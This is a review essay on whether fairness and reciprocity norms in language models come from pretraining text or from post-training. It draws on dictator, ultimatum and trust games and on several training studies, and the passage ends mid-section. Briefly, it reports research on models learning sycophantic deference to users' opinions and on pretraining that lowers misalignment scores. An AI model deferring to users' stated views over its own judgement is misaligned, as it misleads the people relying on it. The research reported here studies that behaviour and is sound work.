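# Human fairness and reciprocity norms in language models: where they come from and whether fine-tuning changes them

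## Fairness games, human results and the stages of training

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. When researchers have them play the small money games that economists use to study people, the models often act much as people do. They share money they could keep, reject low offers and repay trust, sometimes more generously than the average human participant. A fairness norm here means a regular tendency to divide equally, or to reject or punish an unequal division even at a cost to oneself. Reciprocity means answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. AI research also uses "fairness" to mean the absence of bias against demographic groups, which is a separate subject.

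Researchers disagree about where this behaviour comes from. Models are trained first on an enormous body of human writing, and then trained further to act as assistants. Some researchers attribute the behaviour to the writing, some attribute it to the later training, and others doubt that models hold any settled norm whose source needs explaining. Judging between these views requires knowing what the games measure, how people play them, and what each stage of training changes.

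### Dividing a sum of money

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely self-interested dictator keeps everything. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) treats any gift as non-strategic, reflecting generosity, fairness or concern for the other person. Its human benchmark is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, in which dictators gave away about 28% on average. The replication record in FORRT's *Dictator games* lists one reanalysis, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014), which found Engel's results robust except for the coding of experiments that also let dictators take money.

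Dictators differ widely in how much they give. In an experiment in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, they gave 34% on average, but 28% of them kept the whole sum, so the others must have given about 47% on average, close to an equal split.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, usually called the pie. Both players are paid as proposed if the responder accepts, and get nothing otherwise. A self-interested responder takes any positive amount, so a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, note that self-interest alone does not give this prediction, because any division of the pie can be an equilibrium if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less. The near-zero offer follows only when theorists also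 rule out threats that a self-interested responder would not carry out.

In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that people offered an average of 40.4% of the total and rejected 16.2% of offers. The most common offer is half, and responders almost always accept it. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

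An offer of 40% in the ultimatum game is weak evidence of fairness on its own. Güth and Kocher point out that responders reject low offers so often that a proposer who cares only about money does best by offering between 40% and half. Offers fall from about 40% in the ultimatum game to about 28% in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject them, which gives a rough idea of how much of the generosity comes from fear of rejection. Rejections are harder to explain by self-interest, because a responder who refuses two dollars out of ten gives up that money and leaves both players with nothing.

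*Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that stakes have almost no effect on ultimatum offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues did find that offers decline as the pie grows, but by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest pies in their data. They also found that responders reject less often when more is at stake. Entitlement affects offers more than stakes do. When experimenters auctioned the two roles and proposers had paid about twice as much as responders, equal splits almost disappeared and offers settled near a third of the pie.

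Results also differ between societies. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite average offers of 26% among participants in Peru and 51% among participants in Japan, and large differences across a set of 15 societies. In their own pooled data, however, responders' behavior differed by region but proposers' offers did not, and with one exception, standard measures of national culture did not explain the regional differences.

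### Trust and cooperation

The trust game tests whether people repay a favour. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran a version with 7,236 people in six countries. Both players start with 10 units of money. The first player can send any part of that to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player returns as much or as little as they like. A self-interested second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects this sends nothing. Both then end with 10 units, although sending everything would have created 40 to share.

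In practice, first players sent 60% of their money, and second players returned 34% of what they then held. Differences between the six countries, all rich democracies, were fairly small. Kovacs and colleagues compare these results with an earlier meta-analysis, in which the averages were 50% and 37%. Published figures for this game need careful comparison because researchers measure the return against different totals. In the original experiment by Berg and colleagues, as summarised in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, first players sent 51.6% and second players returned about 90% of the amount sent, which is less than a third of the tripled sum. Procedure also affects the results. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that people send significantly different amounts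 when the counterpart is simulated, which matters for any comparison with a machine.

Public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma concern cooperation between players who move at the same time. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) gave models versions of both. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common project. The project doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so each player earns more by keeping the points, whatever the others do. But each ends with 200 points if all four contribute, compared with 100 if none does.

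Their prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with two players. Each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other with 300. Keeping earns a player 100 points more whatever the other does, so a self-interested player keeps in a single round.

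If both players know which round is the last, a self-interested player will keep in that round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start. If instead the game continues after each round with probability *d*, cooperation can be in a player's self-interest. Suppose that each player gives until the other fails to, and then keeps in every later round. Giving in every round earns an expected 200/(1 − *d*) points, and keeping from the start earns 300 + 100*d*/(1 − *d*). Giving does at least as well whenever *d* is one half or more. Cooperation in a repeated game may therefore reflect only foresighted self-interest, which cannot explain cooperation in a single round.

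### Paying to punish

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who acted unfairly. *The effect of altruistic tendency on fairness in third-party punishment* distinguishes punishment by the person treated unfairly from punishment by an onlooker who lost nothing. It counts rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game as the first kind.

Li and Shirado built one game for second-party punishment and one for third-party punishment. In the second-party game, two players start with 100 points each and choose whether to give 50 to the other, who receives double that amount. The player under test has given and the partner has not, so the player has 50 points and the partner has 200. The player may then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In the third-party game, the player watches participant B take from participant C, who loses 50 points while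 B gains 30. The player may again give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. Neither game has a later round in which punishing could benefit the player, so a self-interested player would not punish in either.

Many people still punish unfairness. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, 51% of onlookers punished a dictator who gave nothing. But 14% also punished a dictator who split equally, which suggests that some punishment in these games has little to do with fairness. Rates were lower in *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment*, where onlookers punished about a third of unfair demands, and only 26% when the available penalty was severe. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, participants punished less often, and spent less on punishment, when the wrong was done to someone else rather than to them. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues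 conclude in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* that punishment by onlookers also varies between societies. There is therefore no single human rate to compare a model with, because the rate depends on the size of the penalty, who was wronged and the society.

### A formula for disliking inequality

Economists have tried to capture these results in a single utility function. The best known is that of Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, from 1999, which Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, fit to a language model's choices. For a player who receives *x* while the other receives *y*:

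- when behind (*x* < *y*), utility = *x* − α(*y* − *x*)
- when ahead or level (*x* ≥ *y*), utility = *x* − β(*x* − *y*)

Alpha is the weight a player puts on having less than others, and beta is the weight on having more. Corazzini and colleagues also call beta the guilt parameter. If both are zero, the player cares only about their own money.

Suppose the proposer in a $10 ultimatum game offers *s* dollars, which is less than $5. Accepting would leave the responder 10 − 2*s* dollars behind the proposer, so it is worth *s* − α(10 − 2*s*), while rejecting is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts only if *s* is at least 10α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is $2.50 when α is 0.5 and $3.33 when α is 1. It stays below $5 for any α, so the formula never predicts that a responder will reject an equal split.

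A dictator who gives *g* dollars, up to half, has utility 10 − *g* − β(10 − 2*g*). Each extra dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so utility changes by 2β − 1. The dictator therefore splits the money equally if β is above 0.5, gives nothing if it is below 0.5, and is indifferent among all gifts up to half if it is exactly 0.5.

Corazzini and colleagues put typical human values at 0.6 to 1.0 for alpha and 0.2 to 0.3 for beta. The alphas imply that responders refuse offers below about $2.70 to $3.30, which fits the experiments reasonably well. The betas imply that a typical dictator gives nothing, but dictators give 28% on average. Much of this discrepancy would disappear if some people had a beta above one half and many had one below it. Some dictators keep everything and others give nearly half, which suggests such a mixture. But the formula in this simple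 form can't explain a dictator who prefers giving $2 to any other amount.

The formula also leaves out reciprocity. Güth and Kocher class it as an outcome-based model, meaning that it considers only the final payoffs and not how the players arrived at them. In Li and Shirado's second-party game, paying 6 points to remove 30 from the partner narrows the gap from 150 points to 126, so the formula predicts that anyone with an alpha above 0.25 will punish. The prediction is the same if the partner did nothing wrong and got the 200 points by luck. Someone who punishes an ungenerous partner but not a lucky one is responding to conduct, which the formula does not represent.

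The same ambiguity affects the trust game. If the first player sends *x* of their 10 units, they keep 10 − *x* and the second player holds 10 + 3*x*. A second player with a beta above 0.5 returns 2*x*, which makes their payoffs equal. Someone who only wants equal payoffs therefore returns more when sent more, even if they feel no gratitude. Kovacs and colleagues found signs of both motives. Returns were correlated with willingness to match other people's contributions in a public goods game, their proxy for reciprocity, but giving in the dictator game explained more of the variation than any other factor, about 10%. To isolate reciprocity, a test has to hold the payoffs fixed and vary what the other player did to bring them about.

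### The stages of training

The first stage of training produces the base model. The developer runs a very large body of text through a neural network, which at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. This procedure does not reward fairness as such. A base model produces a fair division when its training has made one a likely continuation of the prompt.

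Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example responses. The common form, instruction tuning, uses examples of requests and good answers. Given the rules of the dictator game, a base model may continue with more rules or a questionnaire for the participants. After instruction tuning, it will normally name an amount.

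Preference optimisation then trains the model on comparisons between responses instead of on examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with an earlier copy of the model as the reference. Researchers who run games often call the result an aligned model. They mean that the checkpoint, a saved version of the model, has gone through preference or reward optimisation, which doesn't prove that it is safe.

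Reasoning training, the most recent stage, teaches a model to write out extended working before it answers. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Li and Shirado class OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models in this sense. They also tested asking an ordinary model to reason step by step, which changes the prompt but not the model's weights.

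Developers mix and repeat these stages, so the order is a simplification, but it is still the order in which a norm could enter. An experiment on a finished assistant cannot show at which stage a norm did enter. For example, Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models on the ultimatum game, five of them tuned to follow instructions. Their results reflect all the training the models had received.

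### Playing and predicting

In the dictator game, a researcher can ask a model how much it will give, or ask it how likely a human participant is to give each possible amount. The two answers need different standards, because human data can show that a prediction is wrong but only that a gift is unusual. A model might predict human gifts very well, putting much of its probability on zero and much of it near half, and still give half every time it plays.

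A base model's own move in a fairness game is nearly the same as its prediction of a human player's move, because it moves by sampling from the probabilities it assigns to the next words of a text. Post-training can make the two differ, since developers then train the model to answer as an assistant with a manner of its own. Advice is a third kind of response. Araujo and Uhlig asked models both to make offers on their own behalf and to tell a human proposer what to offer.

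The human benchmarks fit neither task perfectly. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical stakes, so their 40.4% comes from people dividing real money, while the models in Li and Shirado's games divide points with no monetary value. Li and Shirado also ran each game 100 times per model, which is not equivalent to sampling 100 people. A model that gave 28% on every run would match the human average in the dictator game, even though hardly any individual dictators gave that share.

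## The view that fairness norms come from human text

The inheritance view holds that the fairness language models show in games comes from human text. People in that text share, repay favours, cheat and take revenge, and a network that predicts the text well has to predict which of these a person will do next. On this view, a model splits $10 equally or rejects an insultingly low offer because of what it learned from stories, advice columns, court reports and forum arguments. Post-training may bring out this learned behaviour or make it more regular.

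### Why predicting text involves modelling people

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) sets out the argument behind this view. What people write depends on what they believe and want. Text rarely states these beliefs and goals in full, so a good predictor has to infer them from the preceding words. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial internal representations of an author's or character's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text the models produce.

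Andreas illustrated the idea with a small experiment based on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each written by a single author and not labelled with the author's type. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and the rest fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

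The network had learned to imitate authors with two incompatible sets of beliefs, and the opening of an article determined which authors it imitated. The network as a whole held neither set. If the same holds for conduct, a model trained on the writing of both generous and selfish people can imitate either.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the argument to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. Some of their evidence comes from models' internal activity, which researchers can decompose into features that stand for particular concepts. A decomposition learned on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version. They also note that Claude models express distress at repeated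 harmful requests, although they know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards this.

Fairness could have the same origin. The helpful, decent people in human text tend to share, so a model that simulates a helpful, decent assistant might share too, even if no developer trained it on a dictator game. But the inference is weaker for fairness than for distress, because raters could also make a model generous by rewarding considerate answers. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

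### Text contains selfishness too

Human text contains conflicting approaches to dividing money, including fraud, hard bargaining and game-theory textbooks that prove a rational player in the dictator game keeps everything. Often a norm and its violation appear in the same passage. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David "faced a dilemma", put his own ambitions first and wrote a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent both what David owed a friend and the likelihood that he would not do it.

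Inheritance therefore predicts a range of behaviours, with the context selecting among them. If *a* stands for the kind of person the prompt might be about, the probability of a move is

P(move | prompt) = Σₐ P(*a* | prompt) × P(move | *a*, prompt)

Suppose there are only two kinds of person, one who always splits equally and one who always keeps everything. If the prompt reads like a story about friends, the model might give the first kind a probability of 0.9 and so split equally in 90% of runs. If the prompt reads like an economics exam, it might give that kind a probability of 0.1 and split equally in only 10%. The model has the same knowledge of each kind of person in both cases.

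Post-trained models do select among behaviours according to context. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) reports that the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model departed significantly from its usual play when the prompt cast it as a game theorist, so it had evidently learned from game-theoretic text as well. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), Claude Opus 4.8 played a greedy proposer in the ultimatum game. It still offered an equal split to fair or greedy responders, but kept 89% to 90% when the responder was selfless. That could be good strategy, since a selfless responder is the least likely to reject. Because both models were already post-trained, these results don't show when the models learned the behaviours.

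Some researchers prefer base models for simulating people for the same reason. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) describes pretraining data as billions of snippets, each with a hidden context, and argues that instruction tuning makes a model less representative of the people who wrote the snippets.

A model that gives exactly half on every run, whatever the prompt, does not vary as human text does. To explain such a model, proponents of the inheritance view have to add that something, most plausibly post-training, made it act consistently like one of the many characters in that text. This makes the view hard to refute by watching models play, because almost any conduct appears somewhere in the training data. The view makes firmer predictions about training experiments. Models with different pretraining should stay different after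 identical post-training, and changing how a model's training data describes people should change how the model treats them.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the first prediction on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that models share with people. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset each developer had used. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's, Flan, contains more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, which gave 12 models. If biases come from pretraining, they should be more similar between models that share a base than between models that share a dataset, and the reverse should hold if they come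 from instruction data.

They scored every model on 32 biases. Each score compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version containing something that misleads people. In the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses a level of allocation in both versions, but in the second it must first say whether the level should be more than 74%. A score of 1 means the full human-like bias, 0 means none, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction.

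Models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared an instruction dataset. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping separates its members, with 1 for tight, distinct groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without information about their training matched the division by base model with two exceptions. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had already trained on common datasets.

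A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low, and the two groups overlapped a good deal. The result therefore supports the claim that pretraining mattered more than the instruction data, but gives less support to the paper's stronger claim that pretraining is the primary cause. The design also doesn't isolate the effect of training text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size too, and any of these differences could make models with the same base alike. The experiment swapped only supervised data and left out preference optimisation, and to save computing power it trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Most importantly for fairness, none of the 32 scores measures how a model divides money or responds to an unfair offer. Researchers could apply the same method to fairness, and the result gives them a reason to expect that the base model would matter.

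It also helps explain an earlier result that seems to contradict it. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning introduced or amplified biases. One of these was the certainty effect, the preference for a sure prize over a gamble worth more on average. GPT-3's base model scored 0.00 on this effect, the instruction-tuned version scored 0.24, and a version also trained with RLHF scored 0.67. On this evidence, the biases seem to come from post-training.

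The 2025 experiment suggests that the effect of tuning depends on the base model. After their original tuning, OLMo's scores had moved in the negative direction and T5's in the positive direction on the certainty effect and on one form of belief bias, in which a conclusion's believability distorts judgements of its logic. After the swap, most OLMo-based models remained negative and most T5-based models remained positive. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent tendency that tuning then brings out. The same could be true of fairness, so finding a fair assistant built on a base model that shows no fairness norm would not prove that post-training created the norm. But a latent tendency that nobody can observe before tuning is easy to invoke after the fact, and only an experiment such as the swap makes the idea testable.

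### The base model's influence on the reward

Preference optimisation might seem more likely to erase what a model inherited, since it trains directly on human judgements. In the standard theory of RLHF, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out, the ideal result of training is

π(response) ∝ π_base(response) × exp(β × reward)

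where π_base is the model before this stage and β sets how strongly the reward counts. The odds between two responses are therefore their original odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. Suppose that one model splits equally in 20% of runs and another in 50%, that both otherwise keep everything, and that the reward multiplies the odds of splitting by four. The first model then splits in 50% of runs and the second in 80%. If the factor is 100, the figures are 96% and 99%, and the inherited difference has nearly disappeared from view.

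This calculation assumes that both models receive the same reward. But developers usually build the reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's leanings. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they computed the reward for every token in the vocabulary. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

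Half of the 54 prompts were requests for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half were for something bad. On the first half, the Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma ones did, and words about relationships lower. Both differences reversed on the second half, as they should if the models lean towards different values. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to such words. Llama reward models also ranked words about fairness higher than Gemma ones did when the prompt was for the best thing. When it was for the worst thing, where the ranking should reverse, the difference was not statistically significant.

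To see whether more data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. Even that did not close the gap between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

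These experiments started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so the gap could partly reflect Meta's and Google's tuning. The pretrained models show a matching pattern, however, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ranking single words is also very different from making a decision about money, and a model that rates "Love" above "Freedom" might be no more generous. But the mechanism carries over to fairness. If a base model tends towards equal division, a reward model built on it may share that tendency, and preference optimisation would then reinforce the inherited norm, whereas an independent reward might have corrected it.

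### Training on descriptions of people

The second prediction is that training a model on different text about people will change how it treats them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested this with synthetic-document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated documents, in this case news stories, research papers, forum threads and other texts about how people use AI assistants. They wrote matched sets of these documents from the same 1,625 scenarios. Most users want to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit them in the antisocial set. For example, a researcher who asks for a literature review wants to make findings accessible to the public in the prosocial version, and to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders in the antisocial one. Two further sets described users who pursue legitimate goals of their own or simply want the task done.

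Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, about 11 million words apiece, and had each copy go first in a trust game, with $10 to send or keep. In some versions, the model also saw a record of ten exchanges in which the second player had returned either generous amounts or almost nothing to earlier participants. In others, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the second player still kept the rest.

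| Who decides the return, and the record | Original model | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Device, generous | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Device, exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

After an exploitative record, the antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device. This is close to the test reciprocity requires, since the money works the same way in both cases and only the responsibility for the poor returns differs. A player who cared only about money and took the record as a guide would send nothing to either. The original model barely distinguished the two, so the documents seem to have created or greatly strengthened a reluctance to benefit people who exploit others. However, a model might also send less to the person because it assumes that past conduct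 strongly predicts what a person will do next, while a random device's past results don't predict its next one.

The effect extended to cooperation. In a simulated fishery, five agents share a lake whose fish stock doubles each month up to a limit, so the stock runs out if they catch too many. Groups of only the original model always lasted the full 12 months. When an antisocial agent replaced one member, none of 15 groups lasted that long, compared with 14 of 15 when the replacement was prosocial.

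A small share of antisocial documents was enough to change the models' beliefs. When these documents made up 1% of the training tokens and ordinary web text the rest, models endorsed the antisocial description of users in 64.4% of answers, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. That 1% consisted of about 130 different documents, each repeated about three times. Behaviour followed a different pattern. Models sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 after training on the 1% mixture and $3.51 after training on antisocial documents alone, a modest difference for a hundredfold increase in the share of those documents.

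Other results fit the inheritance view less well. With no record to go on, the original model sent $1.54 to an unfamiliar person, and the antisocial models sent $3.47. The prosocial models sent even more, so the two conditions differ in the expected direction, but training on documents about exploitative users still made the model more trusting. It also made the model more generous in a version of the game where the other player could return nothing. There, the original model gave a person $0, and the antisocial models gave $3.02 on average, with large differences between training runs. Models trained on stories about misbehaving AI gave $6.22. Some of the change therefore probably comes from further training on documents of almost any kind, which may weaken habits from post-training. Comparing the prosocial and antisocial models with each other, rather than with the original model, avoids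 this problem.

The models' forecasts did not explain their choices either. When asked in a separate prompt how much a stranger would return if sent the full $10, the original model predicted $11.30 on average and the antisocial models predicted $9.73. A player who trusted those forecasts and cared only about money would send everything in the first case and nothing in the second, yet the original model sent less than the antisocial models did.

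Kumar and colleagues repeated the work on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and replicated only some of the results. Prosocial models again sent more to an unfamiliar person than antisocial ones ($3.4 against $1.1), and this time the original model fell between them, as expected, at $2.3. But the antisocial models forecast slightly higher returns than the prosocial ones. After an exploitative record, the antisocial models again sent more to a device than to a person ($3.5 against $1.5), but the prosocial models sent the device even more ($6.5), the reverse of the order in Qwen. Descriptions of people changed how both OLMo and Qwen treated them, but the detailed pattern depended on which model was trained.

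The main objection is that both models had already been through post-training when they were trained on the documents. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions of people can change trust and reciprocity in a finished assistant, but not whether those tendencies came from pretraining. Defenders of the inheritance view can fairly reply that pretraining uses the same method, predicting the next token of raw documents, so it could have the same effect. But these documents were one-sided, and they were the last thing the models learned. In pretraining, the same claims would compete with a vast amount of other text, and all of post-training would follow.

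### What pretraining itself has shown

One experiment has closed this gap for a different trait, misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effects without removing them, so pretraining text can shape how a finished assistant behaves. However, the text described AI systems, and the scores did not measure sharing or repayment. Kumar and colleagues also found that this project's documents about misbehaving AI changed Qwen3-32B's trust differently than documents about exploitative people did, so results from text about AI may not hold for text about people.

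No published study appears to have traced fair division in language models to particular pretraining data or tracked it across pretraining checkpoints. Some papers assume that pretraining is the source. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares 25 models, suggests that larger models within a generation cooperate more because they can better represent cooperative norms absorbed during pretraining. This is an interpretation of how finished models play, and the study did not vary their pretraining data. It also found that cooperation rose across generations for some providers and fell for others, which it attributes to changes in how the companies train their models.

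The absence is not due to a technical obstacle. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models at 50 pretraining checkpoints for each size on whether they could keep track of what a character in a story believes. Performance on true and mistaken beliefs diverged during pretraining, well before any assistant training.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied how models come to defer to their users, using moral judgements from 504 pretraining checkpoints across 30 model lineages. It measured how much a user's stated opinion sways a model's verdict. In most lineages with a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, this effect first passed half its final value at that stage. Deference to users therefore seems to develop largely in post-training, even though human text contains plenty of flattery.

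Researchers could run the same checkpoints through the dictator and ultimatum games. If equal splits and rejections of low offers became steadily more common during pretraining, in prompts that read like ordinary human situations, that would be the first direct support for the inheritance view. A stronger test would be to pretrain two copies of a model, one without accounts of people sharing and retaliating, and then give both the same post-training. If both copies ended up equally fair, human descriptions of fairness would not be the source.

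## The view that post-training produces the fairness

The rival view is that post-training makes models fair. The people who write and rate answers for a chatbot favour answers that sound considerate, and training on their examples and judgements makes the model considerate in general, including in money games that no rater ever saw. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) gives the main reason to expect this. Post-training optimises a model for responses that evaluators approve of, which tend to be cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, whereas people in strategic situations often bluff and retaliate. The model should therefore behave as people think they ought to, which is often more fairly than they actually behave.

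### What people approve of and what they do

Psychologists use the term social desirability for the tendency to give answers that others will think well of. A player dividing money in the dictator game has to weigh approval against money, and many keep the money. A rater comparing two model answers can prefer the generous one without giving up any money. If raters mostly prefer equal division, a model trained on their choices will give about half, well above the human average. It should also give about the same amount every time, and no more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer, because raters would approve of the same answer in both games.

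Two findings fit this explanation. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 gave significantly more as dictator when the prompt mentioned that a game host was watching, or asked the model to explain its decision. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) found that GPT-4 overestimated how often people act altruistically in dictator games and underestimated how often they act selfishly, as if its predictions reflected what people approve of rather than what they do.

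Neither finding rules out the inheritance view. Human writing also describes people who behave better when someone is watching, and people write about their generosity more readily than about their selfishness. A model could have learned both patterns during pretraining.

### How training turns a preference into a habit

The mathematics of preference optimisation explains how a moderate preference among raters could produce a model that almost always splits equally. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard version. It first converts raters' choices into rewards, on the assumption that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

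exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B))

where *r*A and *r*B are the two rewards. Only the difference between them matters. With equal rewards the raters divide evenly, and with a difference of 1 about 73% of them prefer the better response.

Training then looks for the response probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model at the start of this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model π has moved from π_ref, as the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. β is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that it determines how much reward is needed to justify moving a given distance from the original model. This β is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's beta.

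At the best possible π, the quantity *r* − β log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every response. If it did not, moving a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Solving for π gives the formula that Christian and colleagues used, except that β now divides the reward instead of multiplying it:

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × exp(reward/β)

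Suppose a model can propose three splits of a sum, each written with the model's share first, and raters like the equal split best. The numbers here are invented.

| Split | Probability before | Reward | Probability after, β = 1 | Probability after, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 60/40 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 80/20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

For β = 1, the three weights are 0.5 × e² = 3.69, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Dividing each by their total of 4.71 gives the probabilities. For β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, so the equal split gets almost all of the probability.

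These rewards imply that 27% of raters would prefer the 60/40 split to the equal one, and that 12% would prefer even the 80/20 split. Yet with the weaker penalty the model splits equally 99% of the time. Preference optimisation can therefore make a model almost always choose what only a majority of raters prefer, which would explain why chatbots vary so much less than human participants. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that this can happen even when training works as intended, because the distribution that training aims for tends to be concentrated in common settings, such as when the penalty is weak.

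The formula also shows why the two views are hard to separate. It multiplies the starting probabilities, and in the example the equal split was already the most likely proposal, so training amplified an existing tendency. Suppose instead that the equal split starts at 0.01 and the other two proposals at 0.30 and 0.69. With the same rewards, the equal split rises only to 0.05 when β is 1, but to 0.64 when β is 0.25. A strong enough reward can thus make a rare behaviour the usual one, although a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. As Rafailov and colleagues note, the starting model is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning rather than the base model, so the tendency that raters amplify may itself come from an earlier part of post-training.

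### Which stage sets a model's values

If raters are responsible for the fairness, models should change most during preference optimisation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined when models' values change. They measured a value by the stance a model takes on questions that call for judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They used 550 such questions on 11 topics, including abortion, climate action and the death penalty. They saved copies of each model at intervals during post-training and sampled five answers per question from each copy. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 92%. Drift is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage.

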